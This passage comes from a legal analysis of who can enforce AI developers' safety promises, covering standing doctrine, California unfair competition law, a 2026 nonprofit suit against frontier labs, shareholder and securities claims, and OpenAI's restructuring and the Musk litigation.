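Companies usually state instead that their contracts give no rights to anyone else. Proskauer's *Claims of Foreign Workers Get Mixed Reception in California Federal Courts*, which discussed an earlier stage of the Wal-Mart case, advised multinationals to consider legal disclaimers in their supplier codes. Companies have reason to avoid the clause above because it would create tens of millions of potential claimants, some of whom might work for a competitor or want to stop AI development altogether. A judge with no background in AI might have to decide whether a test was valid. The developer could no longer resolve a problem by talking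 to one business partner, and the investor would lose a waiver that it could otherwise sell.

### Whether the public should have wider rights

The legal scholar Melvin Eisenberg made an influential case for a different test in *Third-Party Beneficiaries* (1992). As Cantil-Sakauye describes it, he proposed asking whether a lawsuit by the outsider would help achieve what the parties wanted from the contract. He considered "intent" an ambiguous guide, and pointed out that people who make a contract usually think more about performing it than about who could sue if something went wrong. If he is right, a contract's silence about lawsuits is weak evidence that the parties opposed them.

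His approach makes the dissent in *Martinez* more attractive. The government wanted residents to have jobs and had paid for those jobs, but most of them never appeared. Official enforcement can also be poor. In *Astra*, government inspectors had reported that the responsible agency lacked the means to police the ceiling prices, and estimated that clinics had overpaid by $3.9 million in a single month. Congress later sensibly strengthened the agency, but the clinics had a motive to detect overcharging all along. People whom an AI model might harm would have a similar motive to watch its developer, which investors may lack.

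The main argument against wider rights is that they would make promises more expensive and so discourage companies from making them. This is most convincing for published frameworks. If every sentence in a framework gave every reader a right to sue, a developer's lawyers would probably make it shorter and vaguer. Outsiders would then know less about how the company tests its models, and might find it harder to notice when it lowered its standards. The argument is weaker for a negotiated contract that deliberately names the public as a beneficiary, because the parties have already decided that the promise is worth the cost.

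In either case, courts in different states could disagree about whether the same model had passed the same test, and a claimant could delay a beneficial release by mistake or for selfish reasons. Allowing the public to seek only court orders, not damages, would reduce the financial risk but not the risk of delay. A single representative with the right to sue on everyone's behalf would reduce both risks, although a developer would then need to buy off only one enforcer.

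Even Eisenberg's test would do little for the public if AI companies kept making contracts as they do now. The test starts from the contracting parties' aims, and harm to other people, however large, gives them no right if the parties never aimed to prevent it. If a developer and an investor care only about a profitable release, the public may have no contract claim, even if the model is very dangerous.

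## Private lawsuits that do not depend on a contract

People with no rights under a contract may still be able to sue over a broken safety promise, for example because the company misled them or sold them shares. The table lists the main routes in American law, each of which requires a different kind of loss.

| Claim | Who may sue | Loss they must show | What they can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance, negligence and similar claims in federal court | Someone the company has harmed or is about to harm | A concrete, personal injury | Money, or an order to stop |
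| California unfair competition | Mainly customers | Money or property lost because of the practice | Their money back, or an order to stop |
| Reliance on a promise | Someone who reasonably acted on it | Harm from having acted on it | Usually money |
| A public benefit corporation's balancing duty | Stockholders with a large enough holding | None beyond owning the shares | Mainly an order to the directors |
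| Misleading investors | People who traded the shares | A loss on the shares | Money |

### The federal requirement of a personal injury

Federal courts apply a three-part test for standing, which the Supreme Court set out in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The claimant must have an injury that is concrete, personal, and either actual or imminent. The defendant's conduct must have caused it, and a court must be able to remedy it. In *Lujan*, two conservationists objected to American-funded projects abroad that threatened endangered animals. They had visited the habitats and hoped to return some day, but the Court found no imminent injury because they had made no plans to go back.

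*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) made it harder to sue over a breach that has not yet hurt anyone. A credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and serious criminals. It had sent 1,853 of these alerts to businesses and kept the other 6,332 on file. The Court let only the people in the first group claim damages, although Congress had given people a right to sue over such errors. It also held that an intangible harm must closely resemble one that courts have traditionally recognised. By similar reasoning, people would probably be unable to claim damages from a developer that skipped a safety test if no accident followed.

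Courts already apply these rules to AI companies. Raw Story Media, a news publisher, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had removed copyright information from the publisher's articles before using them to train ChatGPT. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024), the judge found that the publisher lacked federal standing.

A small share of a widespread risk fits the test poorly. Suppose a release has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing an accident that would kill a million of America's roughly 340 million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths, but any one resident's chance of dying is about one in 3.4 million. No resident could call their own death imminent, and the injury is hard to call personal because everyone bears the same risk.

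Large organisations can sometimes add up their members' risks to establish standing. In 2006 a federal appeals court let the Natural Resources Defense Council challenge a rule on a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Each member's added risk of skin cancer was about one in 200,000, which implied at least two cases among nearly half a million members. In the AI example, the expected number of deaths in a group of that size would be about 0.15. A year later the same court set a stricter test, requiring both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm.

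Tamlyn Hunt, a Hawaii lawyer and AI safety advocate, sued OpenAI in May 2025 but failed the federal test for standing. As he explained in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he wanted OpenAI to stop offering its products in Hawaii until it could demonstrate safety measures it had itself called for. He also alleged that it had removed guardrails against misinformation, contrary to its earlier public commitments. In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case without deciding whether OpenAI had broken any commitment. The judge noted how often the complaint described what AI "could" or "may" do, and found that Hunt, despite his expertise, had no personal stake because he had not shown how these risks would affect him differently from other residents.

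The judge also doubted that an order would help, because other companies could keep offering comparable systems in Hawaii. On this reasoning, a risk is harder to challenge in court when many companies contribute to it. Hunt cited *Massachusetts v. EPA*, in which the Supreme Court let a state sue over greenhouse gases even though an order could address only part of the problem. The judge answered that Congress had specifically authorised that kind of challenge. According to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025), Hunt amended his complaint in October 2025, and OpenAI again objected that he had shown no injury and that an order would not remedy one.

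### California's unfair competition law

State courts do not have to follow the federal test, so each state can decide who may sue in its courts. California prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and until 2004 it let anyone sue over them on behalf of the general public.

Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, used that rule against Nike. In the 1990s Nike had answered criticism of its suppliers' factories with press releases and letters defending the workers' pay and conditions. Kasky claimed that some of these statements were false. Nike replied that they were part of a public debate and so had broad constitutional protection. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that the statements were commercial speech, because Nike was telling potential customers about its own operations. Nike could therefore be liable if they were misleading. Nike settled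 in 2003 by agreeing to pay $1.5 million to a labour-monitoring group, so no court decided whether the statements were true.

The workers who sued Wal-Mart had to show that it had promised them something, whereas Kasky only had to show that a statement was false. His case probably applies to much of what AI companies tell customers about safety.

However, people like Kasky can no longer bring such a case. California voters approved Proposition 64 in November 2004, after complaints that lawyers were using the law to extract settlements from small businesses. It requires a private claimant to have lost money or property because of the challenged practice, and Kasky had not claimed any loss.

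Customers can still have standing to sue if a false statement led them to buy a product. In 2011 the California Supreme Court held that people who bought locks falsely labeled "Made in U.S.A." had lost money if they would not have bought them without the label. Similarly, if a developer promised to test for dangerous abilities but never intended to run the tests, a subscriber who chose its chatbot because of that promise could ask for a refund and an order against the false statement. But the developer might be able to comply with that order by deleting the promise. A company that made a promise sincerely and openly withdrew it two years later probably hasn't deceived anyone.

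When customers sue AI companies over advertising, the dispute is usually about what they got for their money. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* reports that a federal magistrate judge let part of a proposed class action proceed. The suit concerns how much use Anthropic's most expensive subscriptions allowed.

Some customers claim that AI companies' caution has cost them money. In September 2026, users in Florida and California accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow AI development, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The users argued that the slowdown made their subscriptions less valuable (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Giving standing to people who have lost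 money can therefore help those who want faster development as well as those who want more caution.

### The nonprofits' suit of November 2026

On November 12, 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under the unfair competition law, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They sued in a California state court, so they do not have to pass the test that Hunt failed. Suing five companies at once also weakens the objection that competitors would carry on, though the objection still applies to foreign developers.

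The nonprofits must still satisfy the 2004 rule. Their most likely argument comes from a 2023 case in which the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna. The association's staff had spent time responding to an Aetna policy, and the court counted the cost of that time as a loss. The ruling applies only to organisations responding to a threat to their existing mission, and it excludes the cost of the lawsuit itself. A nonprofit that moved employees from other work to deal with AI incidents might qualify.

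The suit is mainly about dangerous conduct, rather than broken promises. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- having AI systems repeatedly improve themselves
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying models that break into other people's computers
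- deploying models that their developers could lose control of

The nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a harm to the health or comfort of a whole community. Much of their evidence comes from the companies themselves. For example, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

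Hetzscholdt (2026) reports in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* that the nonprofits want a court to stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best ones on the day the suit was filed. They also want to prohibit AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable AI. As of November 13, no court had ruled on the suit and no defendant had filed a response.

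The hacking claim probably has the clearest legal basis, since breaking into computers is already a crime, although the companies can argue that they never intended it. It is much harder to identify a law against developing a more capable model, so that part of the case depends on persuading a judge that doing so is unfair or a nuisance. Hetzscholdt thinks the evidence of control problems is substantial but the requested order is much harder to justify. He objects that the complaint tends to assume that companies can't control a model if they don't fully understand it. The judge would also have to decide how to measure whether a future model was more capable.

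If the nonprofits have standing, they would have both the power and a motive to sue. Their financial reason to sue would be small, because private claimants cannot win damages under this law. A company could still offer to settle by funding work the nonprofits support, as Nike did with Kasky. Claims Journal reports that Florida and a separate group of eight states are also seeking court orders against OpenAI.

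### People who acted on a promise

Even without a contract, a court may enforce a company's promise under a doctrine called promissory estoppel. The company should have expected someone to act on the promise, the person must have reasonably done so, and it must be unjust not to enforce it. In 1992 the Minnesota Supreme Court used the doctrine to uphold a $200,000 award to Dan Cohen, who lost his job after two newspapers broke their promise to keep his name secret.

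Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, was less successful against General Motors. It had given the company tax relief for a car plant, and in 1993 a trial judge ordered General Motors not to move production to Texas. An appeals court reversed the order that year, finding that the company had expressed only a hope of keeping the jobs in Ypsilanti. One of the company's statements had been expressly conditional on market demand.

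An engineer who turned down a better-paid job because an AI company promised to pause dangerous work might have a claim, as might a business that built a product around a promised safeguard. Both could probably recover some of their losses, but a court would be less likely to order the pause. They would also have to explain why it was reasonable to expect the promise to last even though all twelve safety frameworks that METR examined provide for updates. Most members of the public could not show that they relied on a promise. Donors may have relied on a company's stated mission, but on May 18, 2026, a federal jury ruled against Elon Musk in his suit against OpenAI (NY Daily Record, 2026).

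### Stockholders who want directors to balance their duties

Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance profit with other interests, but only stockholders can sue to enforce that duty. The Delaware Code requires the stockholders who sue to own, together, at least 2% of the company's shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, a stake worth $2 million is enough, if that is less than 2%. The Code also states that directors owe no duty to people merely because those people have an interest in the company's public purpose.

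A stock market listing makes this suit far easier to bring. In a private company worth $1 trillion, claimants would need shares worth $20 billion. At Anthropic's closing price of $88.91 on November 20, 2026, they would need about 22,500 shares, worth about $2 million.

Such a suit remains difficult to win. A director's decision satisfies the duty if it was informed and free of conflicts of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Owning stock does not by itself create a conflict. The experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say that Anthropic also has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

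The duty could also help investors who think a company is too cautious. A stockholder who disliked Anthropic's pause on releasing new advanced models could argue that the directors had neglected stockholders' financial interests. The claim would probably fail, because the lenient test protects careful decisions to pause as well as to release.

Stockholders can also bring a derivative suit, in which they sue on the company's behalf, usually because its directors have harmed it. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a stockholder of the ice cream maker Blue Bell sue its directors after contaminated products killed three people. The stockholder alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. An AI company's board that never asked about safety tests might face a similar claim. Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* describes a suit accusing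 Apple's leaders of exposing the company to litigation by knowingly using copyrighted works to develop AI. Damages in a derivative suit normally go to the company rather than to the people its products harmed.

### Misleading statements to investors

Investors can sue if a company misled them about something important and they lost money on its shares as a result. They must usually show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. People who bought shares in a public offering have an easier claim over false statements in the registration document, because they do not have to prove that the company intended to mislead them. In both cases, investors who win normally receive money rather than a court order that the company keep its promise.

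Courts tend to reject claims about vague or aspirational language. After Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned over violations of its ethics code, investors argued that the company had misled them by promoting the code. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017 because a code describes how people should behave and does not guarantee that they will. Google's 2004 prospectus featured the motto "Don't Be Evil", which ABC News notes was not legally binding. Anthropic says its roadmap goals are not hard commitments, so a claim over a missed goal would probably be difficult too.

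Statements about facts carry more risk. Massey Energy, a coal company, told investors that safety was a priority and published favourable injury rates. In 2010 an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people, and Massey's share price fell. Investors sued, claiming that the figures were false. A judge let the case proceed in 2012, and Massey's new owner later settled it for $265 million. The money went to investors, while the miners' families had to pursue their own claims.

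An AI company would face a similar risk if it falsely told investors that it had tested a model. But a company that announces a weaker policy before following it has not misled anyone about the change. Securities law therefore gives companies a reason to describe their current practices accurately, but does not require them to keep those practices. It also encourages them to publish warnings. Anthropic, for example, could use the statement about insurance that the nonprofits quote against it to help show that it had told investors about the risk.

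### What a stock market listing changes

Listing a company on a stock exchange creates many people who could sue, but most of them care mainly about the share price. Suppose skipping a safety test would raise a company's value by 5%, with a 1% chance of an accident that wiped out the company. Its stockholders would gain about 4% on average. If the accident also cost the public ten times the company's value, the expected public loss would be 10% of that value. Stockholders cannot lose more than their investment, so most of that harm would not affect their decision.

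Large investors often own shares in hundreds of other companies, and an accident could damage those too, so an index fund might oppose skipping a safety test. But if the AI company misled investors about the test, the fund could claim only for losses on its shares in that company. If the company skipped the test and nothing went wrong, those shares might never fall, leaving the fund with no loss to claim.

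A listing also lets people who care about safety gain standing by buying shares. A charity could spend $2 million on Anthropic shares and sue over the balancing duty, which was impractical when the threshold was 2% of a private company. If it sued on the company's behalf, it would have to represent the other stockholders fairly, so the directors could object that it had bought the shares to slow the company down. A court would also have to approve any settlement, making it harder for the company to pay the charity to drop the suit.

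## Charitable purpose, attorneys general and the OpenAI restructuring

Most private lawsuits require a claimant who has lost money or suffered an injury. Charity law can't depend on such claimants, because a charity's beneficiaries are often strangers who don't know they have a claim. For example, a donor who leaves money for famine relief cannot name the people who will be hungry in fifty years. The law therefore treats the money as dedicated to a purpose, and the attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, can sue to protect that purpose for the public.

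A charitable purpose is harder to renegotiate than a contract, which the parties can usually agree to cancel. A charity's directors and donors cannot agree to divide its money among themselves. Even if the directors rewrite the charity's charter, money it has already received generally stays tied to the old purpose unless a court approves a change.

OpenAI is the AI industry's main test of these rules because it began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

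### Who can sue besides the attorney general

Attorneys general have many other duties. A survey published in 2016 by Cindy Lott and colleagues counted about 355 full-time-equivalent staff in US state charity offices, or roughly seven per state. Offices that small can miss a great deal, which is one reason to let other people sue.

California's Corporations Code allows a charity's officers, its directors and anyone with a contractual or property interest in its assets to sue over the misuse of those assets. The attorney general can also authorise a private person, called a relator, to bring a case. The relator normally pays for the case, but the attorney general keeps control of it.

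Courts have also allowed people with a "special interest" in a charity to sue. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), a minority of a college's trustees sued to stop the majority from turning it into a conventional medical school. The California Supreme Court let them proceed because it saw no reason to leave enforcement to the attorney general alone. The court wanted to protect charities from harassment by the general public, but it considered trustees less of a risk because they are few and already responsible for the charity.

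Giving donors the same right is more controversial. They know what they asked for, and may watch a charity more closely than a busy official would. In 2005, a California court let a foundation sue over a professorship in heart and chest surgery it had funded at UCLA, after the university failed to appoint someone qualified. Since 2012, the Restatement of American trust law has included the person who created a charitable trust among those who can sue.

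On the other hand, donors have given their money away, often in return for a tax deduction, and may want to control a charity long after its needs have changed. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, told Fortune (2025) that without a binding contract a donor cannot stop a nonprofit from becoming a for-profit company. She compared the donor to a parent who cannot choose a grown child's career. Donors may also have private reasons for suing, especially if they own a competing business.

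### OpenAI's original promises

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit that would not be "organized for the private gain of any person". Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles separate from its legal charter, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

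By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for the computing power they needed. In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and moved nearly all its staff and intellectual property there. Investors' returns were capped, and any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

The cap on investors' returns was high from the start. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, investors as a group would receive more than $250 billion before the nonprofit got its share. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 for a return of up to $20 billion, and $2 billion in 2021 for up to $12 billion. In 2023 it agreed to invest another $10 billion for up to $60 billion, but the $60 billion limit would grow by 20% a year from January 2025, doubling in about four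 years.

A second promise limited what Microsoft could use. OpenAI said in 2019 that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, so Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI. If OpenAI built AGI, the nonprofit could decide that selling it was not in humanity's interest.

The promise depended on how the contract defined AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, recounts a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Under that definition, a dangerous but unprofitable model would not have counted as AGI.

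### How OpenAI changed the terms

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into an independent public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would own shares in the company but no longer control it, and would run charitable programmes in areas such as health care and education. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review that October and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

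Opposition grew in April 2025, when a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta, and former OpenAI employees and others sent both attorneys general an open letter called "Not For Private Gain". On May 5 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Ten days later, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told Bonta that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's mission.

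The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation, a stake worth roughly $130 billion. Microsoft (2025) put its stake at about 27%. Microsoft also gained rights through 2032 to models that OpenAI develops after reaching AGI. If OpenAI claims to have built AGI, an independent panel of experts must now verify the claim before Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue end.

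Six months later the companies rewrote the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that its payments to Microsoft, up to a fixed total, would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence would last until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same.

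| Term | Before | After | Who consented | Who could have blocked the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | Capped, with the excess going to the nonprofit | Not capped | The nonprofit's board, with Microsoft's support | The board, or an attorney general who persuaded a court |
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the whole business | Appoints the company's directors and can halt releases | The nonprofit's board, with Microsoft's support | The board, or an attorney general who persuaded a court |
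| Microsoft's rights to AGI (October 2025) | None | Rights to models and products through 2032 | OpenAI and Microsoft | Either company, or an attorney general during the review |
| Payments to Microsoft (April 2026) | Until experts verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a fixed total | OpenAI and Microsoft | Either company |

The changes to the AGI clause resemble the earlier worked example, in which a developer and its investors jointly waive a pledge that protects other people. Microsoft wanted secure access to future models, OpenAI wanted to sell through other cloud providers, and each could grant what the other wanted. The public had no part in the negotiation. By April, though, the clause was probably a weak safeguard. The October 2025 agreement had already given Microsoft rights to models beyond AGI, so the remaining terms were mostly about money and exclusivity. The clause also gave both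 companies a financial reason to argue about what AGI meant, because it would cut off a partner's revenue once OpenAI declared AGI.

The removal of the profit cap mattered more because the nonprofit gave up a claim of its own. Suppose investors' caps totaled $250 billion, and ignore the nonprofit's other interests. If OpenAI distributed $300 billion in profits, the nonprofit would have received $50 billion under the cap but would now receive $78 billion from its 26% stake. If OpenAI distributed $2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $1.75 trillion under the cap but would now receive only $520 billion. The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if total profits are below about $338 billion and worse if they are higher.

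The real figures are less certain because the caps had grown and future share issues could shrink the nonprofit's 26% stake. The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares it covers. Still, OpenAI had presented the cap as a way to make any outsized profits from AGI benefit humanity. If such profits arrive, the nonprofit is likely to get a much smaller share of them than it would have under the cap.

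### What the attorneys general obtained

Jennings and Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for about 20 commitments. Several are unusually strong for an AI company. On safety and security questions, the public benefit corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the corporation's board, but may attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

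The company must also report publicly on its mission every year. Its senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a committee of the nonprofit's board must be available to do so twice a year.

California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) shows how OpenAI could change the main terms:

| Commitment | Who could change it | What California's attorney general receives |
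|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit appoints the company's directors | The company, with the nonprofit's approval | 21 days' notice |
| The company has the same mission as the nonprofit | The company, with the nonprofit's approval | 21 days' notice |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety | The company, apparently with the nonprofit's approval | No clear right to notice |
| The safety committee can halt releases | The nonprofit | Advance notice of material changes, with no fixed period |
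| A contract gives the committee approval rights over safety decisions | The nonprofit and the company | A prompt copy of material amendments |
| Both headquarters stay in California | The nonprofit and the company | 21 days' notice |

Bonta has a right to be told about most of these changes but cannot veto any of them. The notice is still of some use to him, because the 21-day notice period does not start until OpenAI has supplied all the material facts, and he can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. He could then ask a court to stop the change, but he would have to show that it breached the memorandum or the directors' duties to the charity.

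The memorandum does not require notice of changes to commercial contracts like the one with Microsoft, unless they involve a listed event, such as a change of control. Delaware's attorney general receives advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which probably does not cover an ordinary licence either. The nonprofit's board can also give up the special stock that lets it appoint directors. That would presumably count as a change of control and require notice, but the memorandum leaves the decision to the board.

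Only Bonta's office and OpenAI can enforce the memorandum, in the Superior Court in San Francisco. The public is not a party, and the rules on government contracts described earlier would make it hard for anyone else to claim under it. The memorandum can end only if both sides agree in writing. It has no amendment clause, but under ordinary contract law they could also rewrite it. A future attorney general could therefore agree to release OpenAI from it without anyone else's approval, although the directors would still have to follow charity law.

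The nonprofit's consent is also less independent than it looks. At first, all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board, and the settlement requires only two directors who don't sit on both boards after a year. When the nonprofit approves a change the company proposes, many of the same people are on both sides. OpenAI agreed to train the directors every year on their separate duties, but the company's compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training.

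### Musk v. OpenAI

While the attorneys general negotiated, Musk, as a donor, tried to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose. He had given about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, and left the board in 2018. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court, alleging that they had taken a charity's assets for private gain. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. By then he owned a competitor, xAI.

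Musk asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to block the restructuring before trial. She refused in March 2025 because it was a "toss-up" whether his gifts had created a charitable trust, as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported. She indicated that she would be inclined to stop the restructuring if they had created one. In the same ruling, she found that Musk had standing to continue his claim.

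OpenAI (2025) challenged Musk's standing again that October. It argued that a donor had no special interest in how a charity used a gift. Musk had also sent much of the money through donor-advised funds, accounts at financial firms that legally own the money but usually follow the donor's advice about where to give it. OpenAI said he had therefore given up any interest in the money before OpenAI received it.

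Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments on January 15, 2026. She relied on *Holt*, the UCLA case and the newer Restatement, which drops an earlier statement that donors cannot sue. The donor-advised funds made no difference, because Musk had told them to give to OpenAI and they had done so. She wrote that ruling otherwise would make many charitable gifts much harder to enforce. She also held that California law could apply to a Delaware nonprofit whose main operations and assets were in the state.

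The judge left for trial the question of whether Musk's gifts had created a trust. A gift to a charity can create one if it is made for a specific purpose, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. Musk said he had given the money on condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source, meaning free for others to use and modify. OpenAI denied that the purpose of his gifts was specific enough to create a trust.

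Some of the evidence was awkward for OpenAI. In September 2017 Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI, which he suspected was becoming a startup, and Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. In November Brockman wrote privately that if they became a for-profit company three months after saying they were committed to the nonprofit, "then it was a lie". Other evidence counted against Musk. He had proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, and Altman had sent him a draft of the for-profit subsidiary's terms in 2018.

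The trial lasted three weeks. Musk wanted the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and direct about $150 billion to a charitable trust, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury found that he had sued too late.

Musk had three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, so his claim was too late if the limitation period began before August 2021. OpenAI said it did, because Musk stopped making direct donations in 2017 and the for-profit subsidiary dated from 2019. Musk said the breach was incomplete, or at least hidden from him, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. The jury's verdict against Musk was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Goldman reports that she found substantial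 evidence for the verdict and had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot".

Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that the jury stopped at the first question on its form. It did not decide whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether OpenAI broke the trust's terms, or what the remedy should be. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, said the ruling was substantive because Musk had held back his claims to use against a competitor. Musk called it a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder (2026).

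Both descriptions have some merit. Time limits on lawsuits protect people from having to defend old decisions after memories fade and investors have committed billions of dollars. But they also make it hard for a donor to challenge a charity that changes gradually. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have answered that the nonprofit was still in control and investors' profits were capped. Once those protections had weakened, it could argue that he had waited too long.

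California's attorney general has ten years to bring a claim of this kind and is not bound by the verdict, having taken no part in the case. Other judges can follow the trial court's ruling on donor standing but do not have to, and an appeals court could disagree with it.

Musk's case also shows both sides of the argument about donors. OpenAI could not easily have paid him to drop the case, because he was already one of the richest people in the world and, as a competitor, gained from OpenAI's difficulties. But the same incentives might have led him to press for a remedy that hurt OpenAI even if it did little for the public.

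### Whether the attorneys general settled too cheaply

The best evidence that the attorneys general influenced the restructuring is the difference between OpenAI's first plan and its final one. In December 2024 OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control of its business. Ten months later it accepted a nonprofit that appoints the company's directors and can stop a release. OpenAI might have changed its plan anyway because of public criticism and Musk's lawsuit, but it announced the change after discussions with both offices, and could hardly have completed the restructuring if they had opposed it. *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025) praised Jennings for keeping a nonprofit in control while giving OpenAI the flexibility to compete.

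Some of the plan's opponents gave a similar but less enthusiastic verdict. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by four people including a former OpenAI employee, called the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a "substantial improvement" on the first proposal. They particularly valued the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety, and the committee's power to halt releases. They also noted that OpenAI had renewed its promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. But the promise is in OpenAI's statement of principles, and they thought it would be binding only if it were in the company's legal charter.

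They list many losses. The nonprofit used to manage the whole business and would have governed AGI, but it now has neither role. On matters other than safety and security, directors may weigh profit against the mission, for example when the company lobbies against regulation. Stockholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but they can remove no more than a third of the board in any year. The safety committee's exact powers apparently depend on an unpublished document from September 2024, and its part-time members must oversee a company with thousands of employees.

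Public Citizen, one of the nonprofits behind the November 2026 suit, wanted the attorneys general to refuse. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had been operating as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. After the settlement, Public Citizen's co-president, Robert Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board did remove Altman in November 2023, which might be a counterexample, but his return within days seems to support Weissman's point.

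The stronger the attorneys general's legal case was, the more they could have obtained. Gonzalez Rogers had found it uncertain whether Musk's gifts created a trust. The attorneys general probably had a stronger case than Musk because they could rely on OpenAI's own charter, which dedicated its assets to charity, instead of on his gifts. But a trial could have taken years, and they might have lost and obtained nothing, so it was reasonable to settle. It is harder to see why they accepted a right to notice when they could have asked for a veto over changes to the most important safety terms.

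Their motives were also mixed. Bonta's memorandum begins by praising OpenAI's jobs and tax revenue, and its first numbered term keeps the company's headquarters in California. Both attorneys general are elected, and voters are more likely to notice a large employer leaving than a change in a safety committee's powers. Local interests have influenced such decisions before, as when Pennsylvania's attorney general opposed a charitable trust's plan to sell the Hershey chocolate company in 2002. An official who would refuse a bribe might still weaken conditions in return for a promise of jobs, though there is no proof that Bonta did.

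The settlement may also weaken other enforcers' cases, because a judge may be reluctant to undo a transaction that two state attorneys general have examined and accepted. In Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025), Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the attorneys general could not "sanitize" unlawful conduct with a hasty deal. But before the trial, OpenAI (2026) reminded the court that Musk had once asked for an injunction because the attorneys general had not approved the restructuring.

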